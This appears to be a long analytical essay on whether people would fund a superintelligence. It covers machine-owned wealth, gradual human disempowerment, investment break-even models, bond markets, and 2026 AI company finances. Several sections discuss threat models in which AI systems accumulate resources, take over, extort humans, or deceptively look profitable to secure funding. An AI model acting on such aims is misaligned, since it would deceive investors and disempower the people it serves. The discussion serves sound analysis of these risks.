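If people consume 3% of their wealth a year, their share halves every ln 2/0.03 ≈ 23 years and falls to a tenth of its starting level after 77 years. They can still get richer while their share falls. If interest and growth are both 10%, their wealth grows by 7% a year and is five times as large when their share has halved. If both are 2%, their wealth shrinks by 1% a year.

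But the interest rate can equal the growth rate only if somebody else owns nearly everything and reinvests all of it. If people own everything, their consumption also slows the growth of total wealth, and their share stays at 100%. If people own only part of the wealth and the other owners consume nothing, total wealth grows at *r* − *cs* and people's share shrinks at the rate *c*(1 − *s*). The ratio of people's wealth to the other owners' wealth then halves every 23 years. An entity that started with 0.1% of all wealth, like Alexander's charity, would need about 230 years to reach half. One that started with 10% would need 73 years.

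Alexander's reassurance therefore holds for several lifetimes, and it may hold permanently for his own example, a charity that has to spend money on mathematics. If the charity too spent 3% of its wealth a year, its share would stay at 0.1%, whereas an entity whose only aim is to grow could gain on people and become a danger.

Limited wants would also protect people. Suppose interest and growth are both 10%, and each year people consume a fixed amount equal to 3% of their starting wealth. Setting aside 30% of that wealth would pay for this forever. The other 70% can grow as fast as the economy, so their share of total wealth levels off at 70% of where it began. This fits poorly with the claim that base desires control the economy, because people keep more control when they consume less.

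A person who reinvests would gain just as a machine would. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose automated economy pays a rent to a foreign owner. If the country doesn't tax the rent and the owner reinvests it, the owner's stake climbs towards 70% of the country's capital. In an extreme case where the rent approaches half of output, a full set of taxes still holds foreign ownership below 60%. Taxing the rent at its source works, but a robot tax or a corporate tax doesn't capture it. So governments could slow this shift in ownership if they chose the right tax and could collect it.

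The simple formula may also overstate people's future share, because it gives their assets the same return as the machines'. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares people to landowners in the industrial revolution. In its account, industrialists began with far less capital but earned much higher returns and rapidly overtook the landowners. If people's assets earn 5% a year while the economy grows at 20%, and people still consume 3% of their assets each year, their share shrinks at 18% a year and halves in less than four years.

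*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reaches a similar result in a fuller growth model. People and AI both accumulate capital, but the human share of the economy gradually shrinks toward zero, even if AI respects people's property. Inequality among people may eventually fall again, but that is little comfort if the human economy is small and stagnant while the AI economy booms.

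These calculations assume that something other than a person can own wealth and reinvest it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes technological self-replication from financial self-sustenance. A robot may be able to build other robots without owning the steel required to do so. Until the law or a human owner lets AI-run firms keep what they earn, the machines can multiply, but each will still belong to someone who could sell it and spend the money on, for example, a house.

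### Food and electricity

In ordinary economics, people consume, and investment in machines is worthwhile because it leads to consumption later. The economist Anton Korinek drops this distinction in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), which describes people and machines alike as "entities" that absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and supply work in return. In an article by the Darden School of Business, where he teaches, he says that people consume food and machines absorb electricity, "but the basic economic function is the same".

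In his model, output *Y* depends on human work, machine work and a factor *T* that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy. People and machines between them absorb all of it:

*X*ₕ + *X*ₘ = *Y* = *F*(*A*ₕ*L*ₕ, *A*ₘ*L*ₘ, *T*).

*X* is what each group absorbs, *L* is the work it supplies and *A* is its productivity. Each population grows or shrinks depending on how much it absorbs. While machines are unproductive, they and people only compete, so more of one means fewer of the other. When machines are productive enough, an economy with some machines can support more people than an economy with none. But the factor *T* stays fixed, and Korinek sees the scarcity of such factors as the danger to humanity. He concludes that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible.

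Korinek (2018) notes in the slides *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* that we can view what an entity absorbs as either consumption or investment. Machines could therefore buy what the economy produces, since a machine that buys electricity and sells work occupies the same place in the accounts as a worker who buys lunch. In the short post *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, cousin_it (2026) argues that firms trade to get something in return. Lions would happily eat any food you gave them, but you'd get little back. An AI company can give as well as take, so nothing requires a human to "close the loop".

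How much each side gets depends on its command over resources. Within the market, machines' share depends on what they own at the start and how much they add by being more productive or more patient. Outside the market, they might gain resources through superior intelligence or brute force. Korinek mentions computer viruses, which absorb resources without owning anything. His framework can describe all of these routes, but it takes the machines' initial endowment as given and does not explain who would provide it.

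Korinek points to possible signs in the present economy, such as a falling labour share and rising pay for programmers. The Darden article describes Google and Facebook as the most tangible artificial agents of the time, and the $20 billion that technology companies spent on server farms in 2018 as resources these agents absorbed. The server example is the weakest part of his case, because the companies' demand for servers was derived demand. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes demand for AI agents that search and negotiate on someone's behalf as derived too.

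### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues suggest how today's economy might turn into one like Korinek's without anyone planning it. They think consumer choice and the need for human labour have kept the economy serving people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, so firms that ignore consumers usually fail. Workers receive about 60% of income, and firms and governments depend on people who are healthy, educated and willing to work.

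Employers who can automate work have less reason to care about their workers' wellbeing. Workers without wages also have less to spend, so firms give them less attention as customers. On their website, Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have stayed aligned with human interests "only because of the necessity of human participation". A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to listen to its citizens, and AI companies can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

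The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may get richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, as in the example with 10% growth. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford what they need.

Formal theory supports the part of the argument about labour. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that self-replicating machines raise growth and lower the labour share. *We Won't be Missed* models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, the labour share converges to zero and wages converge to the cost of the compute that could do the same job. People might keep some work that growth doesn't depend on. This result concerns the very long run, however. If the labour share took two centuries to reach zero, workers could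 remain customers for a long time.

As with the battery company, no one in this account has to finance a closed loop, because each step pays for itself. That makes the change harder to block, since investors and voters never face a single decision they could reject. But the change isn't instant either. A commenter on Slate Star Codex objected in 2016 that the economy can move only as fast as people put AIs in charge, and that even if nearly everyone became obsolete, a few million extremely rich people would still be buying.

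A common objection is that people don't need wages to have influence. Retirees live on savings and pensions, and everyone could similarly live on shares in an automated economy or the proceeds of a tax on AI. Based on the calculation above, people would keep their influence this way only if their assets earned about as much as the machines' assets and they did not consume much faster than the other owners.

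Another objection is that a vastly larger economy could feed and house people with a tiny fraction of its output. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that, however large the economy is, an AI able to outbid people for land, energy and materials leaves them with less if bargaining fails. In its model, institutions that rest on mutual advantage protect people only while the AI's dependence on them and its cost of conflict together exceed the share that people need. The paper accepts that laws would be enough if they still bound the AI after people had lost their leverage, so the disagreement is largely about whether such laws could last.

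Even if humans do live well, as some people expect, that gives little support to the claim about funding. A population of comfortable pensioners with 1% of the wealth could not cut off funding for a project that the owners of the other 99% wanted.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. A defender of the claim would dispute that assumption. If households are getting poorer and states are ceasing to work for them, it is not obvious who keeps paying for better AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas partly answer this, because the firms in their model keep buying AI while their customers lose income, but the model covers only one period. Kulveit and colleagues explain plausibly why firms would replace people, but less convincingly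 why the money for new AI models would keep coming throughout.

### An automated economy that people steer by shopping

People could still have a role as buyers in a fully automated economy. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (McAllester, 2026) describes an economy in which no human works or manages anything. Its goal is to produce what people buy, weighted by the prices they pay, so purchases act as votes, as in Hutt's comparison. McAllester uses a theorem by the Soviet economist Leonid Kantorovich to show how such an economy could work without a central planner.

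Each process in the model turns some goods into others. People buy some of these goods, such as cars, but never the "internal" goods, such as engines that go only into cars, so internal goods have no market price. Kantorovich's method gives each internal good a "shadow price" based on what it contributes to the goods people buy. If a car sells for $20,000 and everything except its engine costs $14,000, the engine's shadow price is $6,000. A production plan is optimal, meaning no small change would improve it, exactly when there are shadow prices at which every running process breaks even and no idle process could make a profit. Competing AI firms that pursue profit at those prices would therefore arrive at the same kind of plan as a central computer.

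Under this rule, an optimal plan would not run a closed loop of steel and robots if it used electricity that could heat homes and its steel never ended up in anything people buy. The electricity would have a positive price, but the steel and the robots would have a shadow price of zero, so running the loop would cost money and bring in no revenue.

This is close to the economy described in the claim about superintelligence, but McAllester assumes that the economy's goal is to serve human buyers and derives the theorem from that assumption. He argues that an automated economy *should* have this goal, but leaves open whether pursuing it automatically would have "alignment vulnerabilities". The shadow prices may be one, since shoppers never see them. In a long chain of suppliers, people would set the prices at the end and software would calculate all the others, which is where Alexander expected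 drift.

A more basic problem is that people might not be the only buyers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that if AIs can own property and decide what to consume, their preferences will also affect prices. The steel loop could then trade steel for electricity with a machine that wanted steel. McAllester's model has no owners who save and no growth, so it cannot show whether human spending would keep its influence over decades. He does suggest that purchases would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income, but he leaves questions of fairness aside. In an economy without wages, such an income would also determine whether most people could buy anything.

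### Starting one by mistake

The steel loop, von Neumann's model and Korinek's framework show that a machine economy is possible if the machines already exist and are free to use their own output. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to explaining how one might start. They begin with an economy that serves people perfectly and ask whether it would stay that way.

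Each firm in the model has one machine, whose software divides the machine's output between new machines and consumer goods. The efficient software makes exactly one replacement and gives people the rest. If a small error produces software that makes 1.01 replacements, that version gives people slightly less and spreads slightly faster. Starting from equal numbers, it would outnumber the original 2.7 to 1 after a hundred rounds if nothing stopped it.

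If buyers can read the software exactly, they pay less for machines that overproduce machines, so firms stop using them and the faulty version dies out. If buyers can judge a machine only by imperfect signs of its performance, prices correct large errors much better than small ones. When an error is ten times smaller, its advantage in copying itself is also about ten times smaller, but the market's correction weakens by more than that, so small enough errors spread, one after another. Ely and Szentes prove that with any lack of transparency, however slight, the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

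This result is worse news than a falling ownership share, because consumers own all the firms and all the electricity in the model's basic set-up. Owning the machines does not help people who can't tell what the machines are doing. The result also explains how Alexander's accident could happen. Many buyers each accept a machine that is very slightly wrong, and together their purchases lead to a closed loop that nobody wanted or paid for.

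The proof shows where the economy ends up, though, not how long it takes, and the people in the model are oddly passive. Real people would surely notice empty shops long before consumption reached zero, and could ban the machines or switch them off. *The Selfish Machine* makes a related objection to arguments from natural selection, which is that even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish machines, because people choose which AIs to copy and can choose docile ones, as they did with domestic animals. It accepts that AIs reproducing without human supervision would be a grave danger. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because breeding for docility works only if the breeder can recognise it, and Ely and Szentes assume that buyers cannot recognise it perfectly.

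*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to expect that people will get worse at checking machines' work. As machines do more of the work in firms, people still decide what they want, but machines carry it out and a shrinking number of overstretched people take responsibility for the results. With fewer junior jobs, fewer people gain the experience needed to check those results. The paper calls the end point a "Hollow Economy", with explosive growth in measured activity and very little human control. According to the paper, AI-generated practice for trainees, shared systems for verification and proper pricing of liability could prevent this. Households might still be the customers in a Hollow Economy, so it could go wrong without becoming a machine economy. But investors who no longer understand what they own would struggle to withhold money from the parts that don't serve them.

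Alexander doubted that there would be enough time for any of these routes. He expected a superintelligence to emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build an entire economy around such systems. If he is right, machine customers will arrive too late to pay for the first superintelligence, and the money will have to come from people willing to wait for a return.

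## Economic models: how much would people pay in advance?

An investor who pays for a superintelligence before it returns anything is making a bet. Its value depends on the chance that the project succeeds (*p*), the size of the return if it does (*V*), the share of that return the investor can keep (*k*), and the delay in years (*T*). It also depends on the discount rate (*r*), the yearly return that the investor demands for waiting. If the investor spends *I* today, the bet breaks even when

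*V* = *I*(1 + *r*)^*T* / (*pk*).

Suppose an investor spends $1 trillion for a 10% chance of success in ten years, uses a discount rate of 8% and would keep the whole return. At 8% a year, $1 trillion grows to $2.16 trillion in ten years. Because the chance of success is 10%, a successful project would have to return ten times that, or about $21.6 trillion, for the investor to break even on average.

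That is less outlandish than it sounds. A prize of $21.6 trillion is worth about as much as a profit of $1.7 trillion a year for ever. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the pay of all the world's workers at around $50 trillion a year. A developer whose system took over 3.5% of that work, and who kept all the pay after running costs, would break even. But the answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

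| Change to the example | Prize needed |
|---|---|
| None | $21.6 trillion |
| Success takes 20 years | $46.6 trillion |
| The chance of success is 1% | $216 trillion |
| The investor keeps 10% of the gains | $216 trillion |
| The discount rate is 4% | $14.8 trillion |
| The discount rate is 31% | $149 trillion |

Competition between developers reduces the share of the gains that an investor can keep. Suppose the best system saves a customer $100 after running costs. A developer without rivals could charge almost $100 more than those costs. If a rival's system saves $90, and the rival cuts its price to running costs, the developer of the better system can earn only $10 and the customer gets the other $90. To justify the investment, the gains then have to be worth $216 trillion in total, or about $17 trillion a year, which is over a third of the world's pay. If the two systems are equally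 good, the developers keep none of the gains, so no amount is large enough to justify the investment.

A system could serve people extremely well and still be a bad investment, because investors care about what they can charge. This complicates the premise that resources follow human wants. But competition can also increase the incentive to invest, because a company that expects a rival's system to destroy its existing business will count the losses it avoids as part of the return.

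Investors can also pay in stages. Suppose $200 billion covers the first two years, after which there is a 25% chance that the project looks promising. The investors spend the other $800 billion only if it does, with a 40% chance of success. The overall chance is still 10%, but most failures now lose only $200 billion, and the prize needed falls from $21.6 trillion to about $8 trillion. Staging makes a project like this much easier to start and gives funders a natural point at which to stop.

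Nobody knows how much AI will add to the economy. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares published forecasts of AI's effect on growth and applies them to US GDP. By 2035, the gap between them is nearly a quadrillion dollars, so an investor can justify almost any sum by choosing a forecast that supports it.

### Why abundance can discourage saving

The discount rate is not fixed either, and expectations about AI could raise it. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today, since an extra dollar will matter less to them then than it does now. Economists express this with the Ramsey rule:

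real interest rate = impatience + aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth.

The real interest rate is the interest rate after inflation. Impatience is the yearly rate at which people discount enjoyment only because it comes later. Aversion to uneven consumption measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people consume more. At an aversion of 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them.

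*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses an impatience of 1% and an aversion of 1 for a rough calculation. Growth of 2% a year then implies a real interest rate of 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%. Growth of 30%, the paper's benchmark for an economy transformed by AI, implies an unprecedented rate of 31%. At that rate, the $1 trillion bet needs a prize of $149 trillion.

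The more people believe in AI-driven abundance, the less they will pay now for a fixed sum of money later. But a successful developer would own a share of an economy that had grown enormously. After ten years of 30% growth, the economy is almost 14 times as large. With an aversion of 1, the larger economy and the higher interest rate nearly cancel out, so a claim on 1% of the economy in ten years' time is worth about the same today whether growth is 2% or 30%. With an aversion of 2, the interest rate is 5% under slow growth and 61% under fast growth, and the claim is worth only about a sixth as much under fast growth. Chow and colleagues treat share prices as a poor guide to what investors expect from AI, because faster growth could raise or lower them.

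The rule also assumes that growth makes an extra dollar less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues themselves cite the economist Philip Trammell's result that an extra dollar can stay valuable however rich people become, if growth keeps bringing new kinds of goods. If AI made it possible to buy an extra fifty years of healthy life, for example, people might save heavily to afford it. They might also save to keep up with one another. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that accept lower returns on productive investments because holding wealth gives them a strategic advantage. Interest rates still rise in that model, but machines become easier to finance than the rates suggest.

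Saving matters even more once machines can do all the work. In the simplest models that Trammell and Korinek review, the growth rate of such an economy equals the saving rate times the output per dollar of capital. If a dollar of capital produces 50 cents a year and nothing wears out, saving 20% of output gives 10% growth, and 30% growth would require saving 60%. If people stopped saving because they expected abundance, the economy would stop growing before it produced that abundance.

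Trammell and Korinek describe two models in which AI itself changes how much people save. In the first, by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, nobody saves while a dollar invested in machines returns less than a dollar. Once AI raises the return enough to compensate people for waiting, they begin to save and growth takes off. In the second, by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff, better robots cut the wages that the young save from, which causes a savings shortage like the one in *Robots Are Us*. Trammell and Korinek add that, in practice, owners save more of their income than workers do, so moving income to owners should increase the funds available for investment.

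### What bond markets seem to expect

If investors expected AI to transform growth soon, long-term real interest rates should be high. The same is true if they expected AI to kill everyone, because people would have little reason to save. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) found that real rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low, and concluded that either AI of this kind was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly underestimating its likelihood.

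The argument depends on growth and interest rates moving together in practice, which earlier research had disputed. Chow and colleagues tested this with inflation-linked bonds, which measure real rates more directly than ordinary bonds, and with professional forecasts for 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth went with higher real rates. But none of these countries was forecast to grow at close to 30%, so applying the relationship to AI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

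Which explanation was right may not matter for funding. When most savers doubt that AI will change much, they lend at low interest rates. This keeps the discount rate low, and a minority who believe in superintelligence can use the money to build it.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Good news about AI seems to have lowered interest rates, whereas the Ramsey rule predicts that rates will rise if the news raises expected growth.

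In a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have to reduce expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or reduce the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by about 0.1 points. They find these changes surprisingly large and discuss other explanations:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while lowering the expected consumption of the people who buy bonds.
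- AI may enrich wealthy households that save most of their gains, as the economist Ricardo Caballero argues. The extra savings push interest rates down and help to sustain investment in AI.
- AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. The price of insurance against a US default gives little support to this, since it hardly moved around the releases.

Their data cannot show which explanation is right. Caballero's would most weaken the claim that people will deprive AI of money, because each advance would make the next one cheaper to finance. It also resembles Imas's island, where rich owners had more savings than uses for them. However, thirty releases are a small sample, and the results lose significance when Andrews and Farboodi drop certain pairs of dates.

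### GATE and the $25 trillion budget

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) approaches the question from the other side. Instead of inferring what investors believe, it calculates what they ought to spend if AI will eventually automate everything. Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI, and GATE is its model of the world economy, which works as a loop:

1. Part of the world's output goes into chips, data centres and research on better hardware and software.
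2. The resulting compute trains more capable AI, which can do a larger fraction of all work tasks.
3. More compute runs this AI as "digital workers", who produce alongside people and ordinary capital.
4. Output rises, and part of it goes back into step 1.

An imaginary "social planner" decides how much to invest at each moment to give a typical household the most valuable consumption over time. Spending $1 on chips leaves $1 less for consumption or other investment now, but lets automation start earlier. As in the Ramsey rule, the planner values an extra dollar less once households are rich.

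Potlogea and Ho report that the planner's optimal AI investment for 2025 is still $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, and that most of it would come long before the benefits. They explain this by comparing it with the $50 trillion that workers earn each year. If full automation is worth that much a year, $25 trillion pays for itself by bringing automation forward by six months, provided automation is close. If automation is ten years away and the discount rate is 8%, a year's gain is worth only about $23 trillion today.

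Several assumptions produce this result. Enough compute eventually automates every task, and in the basic version the planner knows this for certain. Software can replace people even in physical work, without the cost of robots. The payoff also starts early, since growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do just 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho consider the model's prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

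An "R&D wedge", intended to make the model more realistic, makes research seem only a tenth as effective to the planner because other firms capture most of its benefits. Adding this wedge barely changed the model's investment in 2025. Also adding a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks reduced investment to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending.

The R&D wedge has a much weaker effect than competition does in the break-even example, where keeping a tenth of the gains made the necessary prize ten times as large. According to the technical paper on *GATE*, the wedge reduces only the apparent return on research, and the planner still receives the full benefit of buying more chips. The model has no rival developers, prices or interest rates, so it can't show whether a private investor would recover the money. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world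 may be investing too little in AI, but they accept that investors may see something the model leaves out.

GATE counts against the blocking prediction in one respect, because it implies that consumers with ordinary wants could have good reason to pay for AI years in advance, and to pay far more than companies had spent by 2025. It doesn't support the idea that they would pay for a machine that ignores those wants, since the model's planner acts only to serve household consumption.

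### A prize that might kill the investors

GATE also leaves out the risk that AI takes over and causes human extinction, which *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) includes. In that model, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal for safety research, and in many cases would prefer not to build the technology at all.

The extinction risk worth accepting depends on how much better life could become. If life in a world of abundance is at most 20% better than life now, no amount of wealth justifies an extinction risk above 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17%. If it is at most 5% better, the limit is just under 5%. Growiec and Prettner find that their result can be overturned only if there is no upper limit on how good life can become, so that enough wealth could compensate for any risk short of certain death. Even then, the planner in their model would pay a large amount to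 make extinction less likely.

An investor's calculation is different. If one success in five kills everyone, the investor's chance of collecting the prize in the $1 trillion bet falls from 10% to 8%, and the prize needed rises from $21.6 trillion to $27 trillion. A danger that might lead the planner to abandon the project lowers the investor's chance of collecting only as much as a modest technical setback would. The investor would die as well, but may expect somebody else to build the system anyway. Growiec and Prettner point out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the risk of doom at roughly 10–25% and have carried on.

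Their model therefore gives people good reason to block a dangerous superintelligence, but it is weak evidence that they will. Governments could act more like the model's planner, but investors deciding separately have little reason to do so.

### When the system wants something else

The same arithmetic applies to a system that might keep the returns for itself. If investors think a successful system has a 50% chance of giving them nothing, the prize they need doubles to $43 trillion. They would refuse to invest however large the prize only if they were sure they would get nothing. A system that wanted their money would have a reason to look profitable for as long as it needed them.

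In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, asks what happens after such a system exists. He assumes that it cares nothing for people and wants, say, as many paperclips as possible, so it needs zinc, which people own. He weakens people's position in the model step by step and argues that the system would often have reasons not to take everything.

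At first, governments can punish the system, and it buys zinc if the threat is credible. Then it becomes too strong to punish, but people can move to a rival system's territory. They leave if it takes too much, so a patient system takes only some of their zinc. Finally, there is no rival to flee to. The system still does better by taxing people than by robbing them if it cares enough about future output, because people who lose everything stop mining. Suppose robbery yields 100 units of zinc this year and 5 a year afterwards, while taxation yields 40 every year. The system prefers taxation if it values next year's zinc at more than about 63% of this year's.

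His last model removes even this long-term interest. The system has one chance to deal with people and could simply seize whatever they have. But it cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined. If people produce only enough for themselves, robbery yields almost nothing, and the system has to pay in advance to get more. People then deliver, because otherwise it would take what little they have. Thompson borrows this "trade on credit" from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The system pays if

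β ≥ *I*/*E*,

where *E* is its gain from trade, *I* is its gain from ignoring people and using its resources elsewhere, and β is the value it puts on a later gain relative to an immediate one.

This power to withhold gives people some protection, but it does little to support the claim that they would deny such a system resources. In Thompson's model, people sell the system zinc for its paperclips, which nobody else wants, because it can pay enough to leave them better off. To stop it, they would have to turn down a profitable sale. Thompson treats humanity as a single player, so his model doesn't show whether millions of separate owners could jointly refuse to sell.

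The protection also depends on the system's alternatives. Suppose a shipment of zinc is worth $10 million to the system and people charge $4 million, so *E* is $6 million. If its own robots could mine the same zinc for $9 million, *I* is $1 million, and even a very impatient system (β of 0.17) would trade. If the robots could do it for $5 million, β would have to be at least 0.83. At $4 million or less, no degree of patience would be enough. People could lower their price, but not below what they need to live on. Patience can also make trade less likely, because a patient system is more willing to spend years building its own mines.

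Thompson's main answer is comparative advantage. Even a system that is better than people at everything might leave mining to them, because its computing power is more valuable when it designs spacecraft. This argument holds while computing power is scarce. If the system can build another robot whenever it needs one, mining takes nothing away from spacecraft design, and people have to cost less than that robot. People also occupy land and use energy that the robot could use.

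In his conclusion, Thompson considers a system that no longer relies on human inputs. He expects it to have little reason to steal, though it might do great damage by accident, for instance through pollution. People could try to bribe it to be more careful, and the greater the damage, the more they would be willing to offer. But the bribe has to be something the system wants and cannot easily make or take, and someone has to enforce the agreement.

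## The financial record: who has paid before the payoff

OpenAI's customers paid it about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its costs were more than twice that. AI companies have usually covered such shortfalls with money from venture investors, profitable technology companies, lenders, chip makers that invest in their own customers, or governments. These funders want different things in return, so different events would make them stop providing money.

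The table compares OpenAI with its main rival, Anthropic, and with Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a laboratory that sells nothing.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion | None known |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion | Unpublished |
| Costs covered by customers | 43% | 97% | None known |
| Compute planned or committed | $856 billion | $475–800 billion | Unpublished |
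| Valuation | $1.25 trillion (sought) | $1.4 trillion | $32 billion |

The comparison is rough because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, whereas OpenAI leaves its partners' cut out of some of these sales (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). OpenAI's loss also includes pay in shares, so its employees are waiting for part of their money too. Its own adjusted loss, which presumably excludes this pay, was $10.9 billion.

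### Customers pay for models they have not ordered

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). But it spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts cited in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026), and customers covered only 38% of that.

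The gap has since grown in dollars. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, even though it expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion. In a July presentation, it put the total for 2026 to 2030 at $278 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that the same presentation raised planned compute spending from $600 billion to $856 billion. But OpenAI's adjusted operating loss fell relative to revenue, from 150% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 109% in the third.

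Anthropic's accounts are more detailed, because in October 2026 it filed the prospectus that US companies must publish before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that first-half revenue was about 13.5 times as high as a year before. The net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and this increase counts as a loss although no money leaves the company. Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

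Anthropic's spending in those six months matters more for the claim about superintelligence. According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), the company spent $2.4 billion on running its models for customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models. So of every dollar customers paid, about 15 cents covered the cost of serving them and 60 cents went towards later systems.

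About 80% of the revenue came from businesses that pay by usage for help with tasks such as coding and accounting. These customers paid for much of the research, though they had not ordered a superintelligence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the core business plan is to get AI to improve itself, or "closing the loop", and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. This is close to the case in which a company serves people as a means to something else.

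Customers want the next model because it will write better code, and they will probably want the one after it for the same reason. It is less clear that they would want a system whose main job is to do AI research inside the company, though they would presumably still buy whatever that research produced.

Most of Anthropic's customers can also reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and by June 2026 customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to cloud computing, or about $44 for every dollar that customers have promised. Other counts of its commitments are higher. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts $630 billion across seven contracts and reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of this, while Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion.

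If demand collapsed, these contracts would eventually ruin Anthropic unless it found other money. At first, though, they could help its research, because Anthropic would have to pay for the computers whether or not customers used them, and its researchers could use the spare capacity. Tully reports that Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it sold shares to the public, enough to keep paying for some time.

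### Investors who plan to sell to other investors

In the break-even example, an investor waited ten years to be paid. Real investors have often waited much less, because they can sell their shares before the system earns anything.

Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private round in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). In November it sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the sum raised at a record $81.3 billion, while Dina puts it at more than $100 billion. By early December the company was worth $1.4 trillion. Allowing for the new shares, an investor from the May round had gained roughly a third on paper. None of that gain had to come from customers. Mowshowitz titles one part of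 his reading "There Will Be No Dividends", so for now shareholders can get their money back only by selling their shares.

This makes a distant payoff much easier to finance. Nobody has to wait ten years if twenty investors in a row each wait six months. But each has to believe the next one will turn up, and that belief can disappear long before anyone learns whether the system works.

In the autumn, OpenAI lowered the target for its funding round from about $30 billion to up to $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments (HedgeCo.Net, 2026, *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*). It had secured about $11 billion. AI-related shares had just fallen sharply, and investors were asking whether spending on data centres and chips would earn an adequate return. OpenAI also planned to approach family offices and wealthy individuals. In December it was still trying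 to close the round, and an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that the two "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another" in value.

So investors do withhold money, which is a mild form of blocking. But their reported reasons were about profit, not about whether a superintelligence would serve people. An investor with the same doubts about a cancer drug or a restaurant chain would have treated it the same way.

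Investors also distinguish between companies. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price while US share indexes were at seven-month lows. This gives some support to redirection, since the company that earned more from its customers raised money more easily. But shareholders have little control over what Anthropic builds. Seven co-founders hold most of the power through a special class of shares, so a shareholder who objected to self-improving AI could sell but would probably not win a vote.

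### Safe Superintelligence, a company with nothing to sell

OpenAI and Anthropic's work for customers is hard to separate from their research. SSI has no customers, so it is the closest thing to a real test of whether people will fund a superintelligence that gives consumers nothing while it is being developed.

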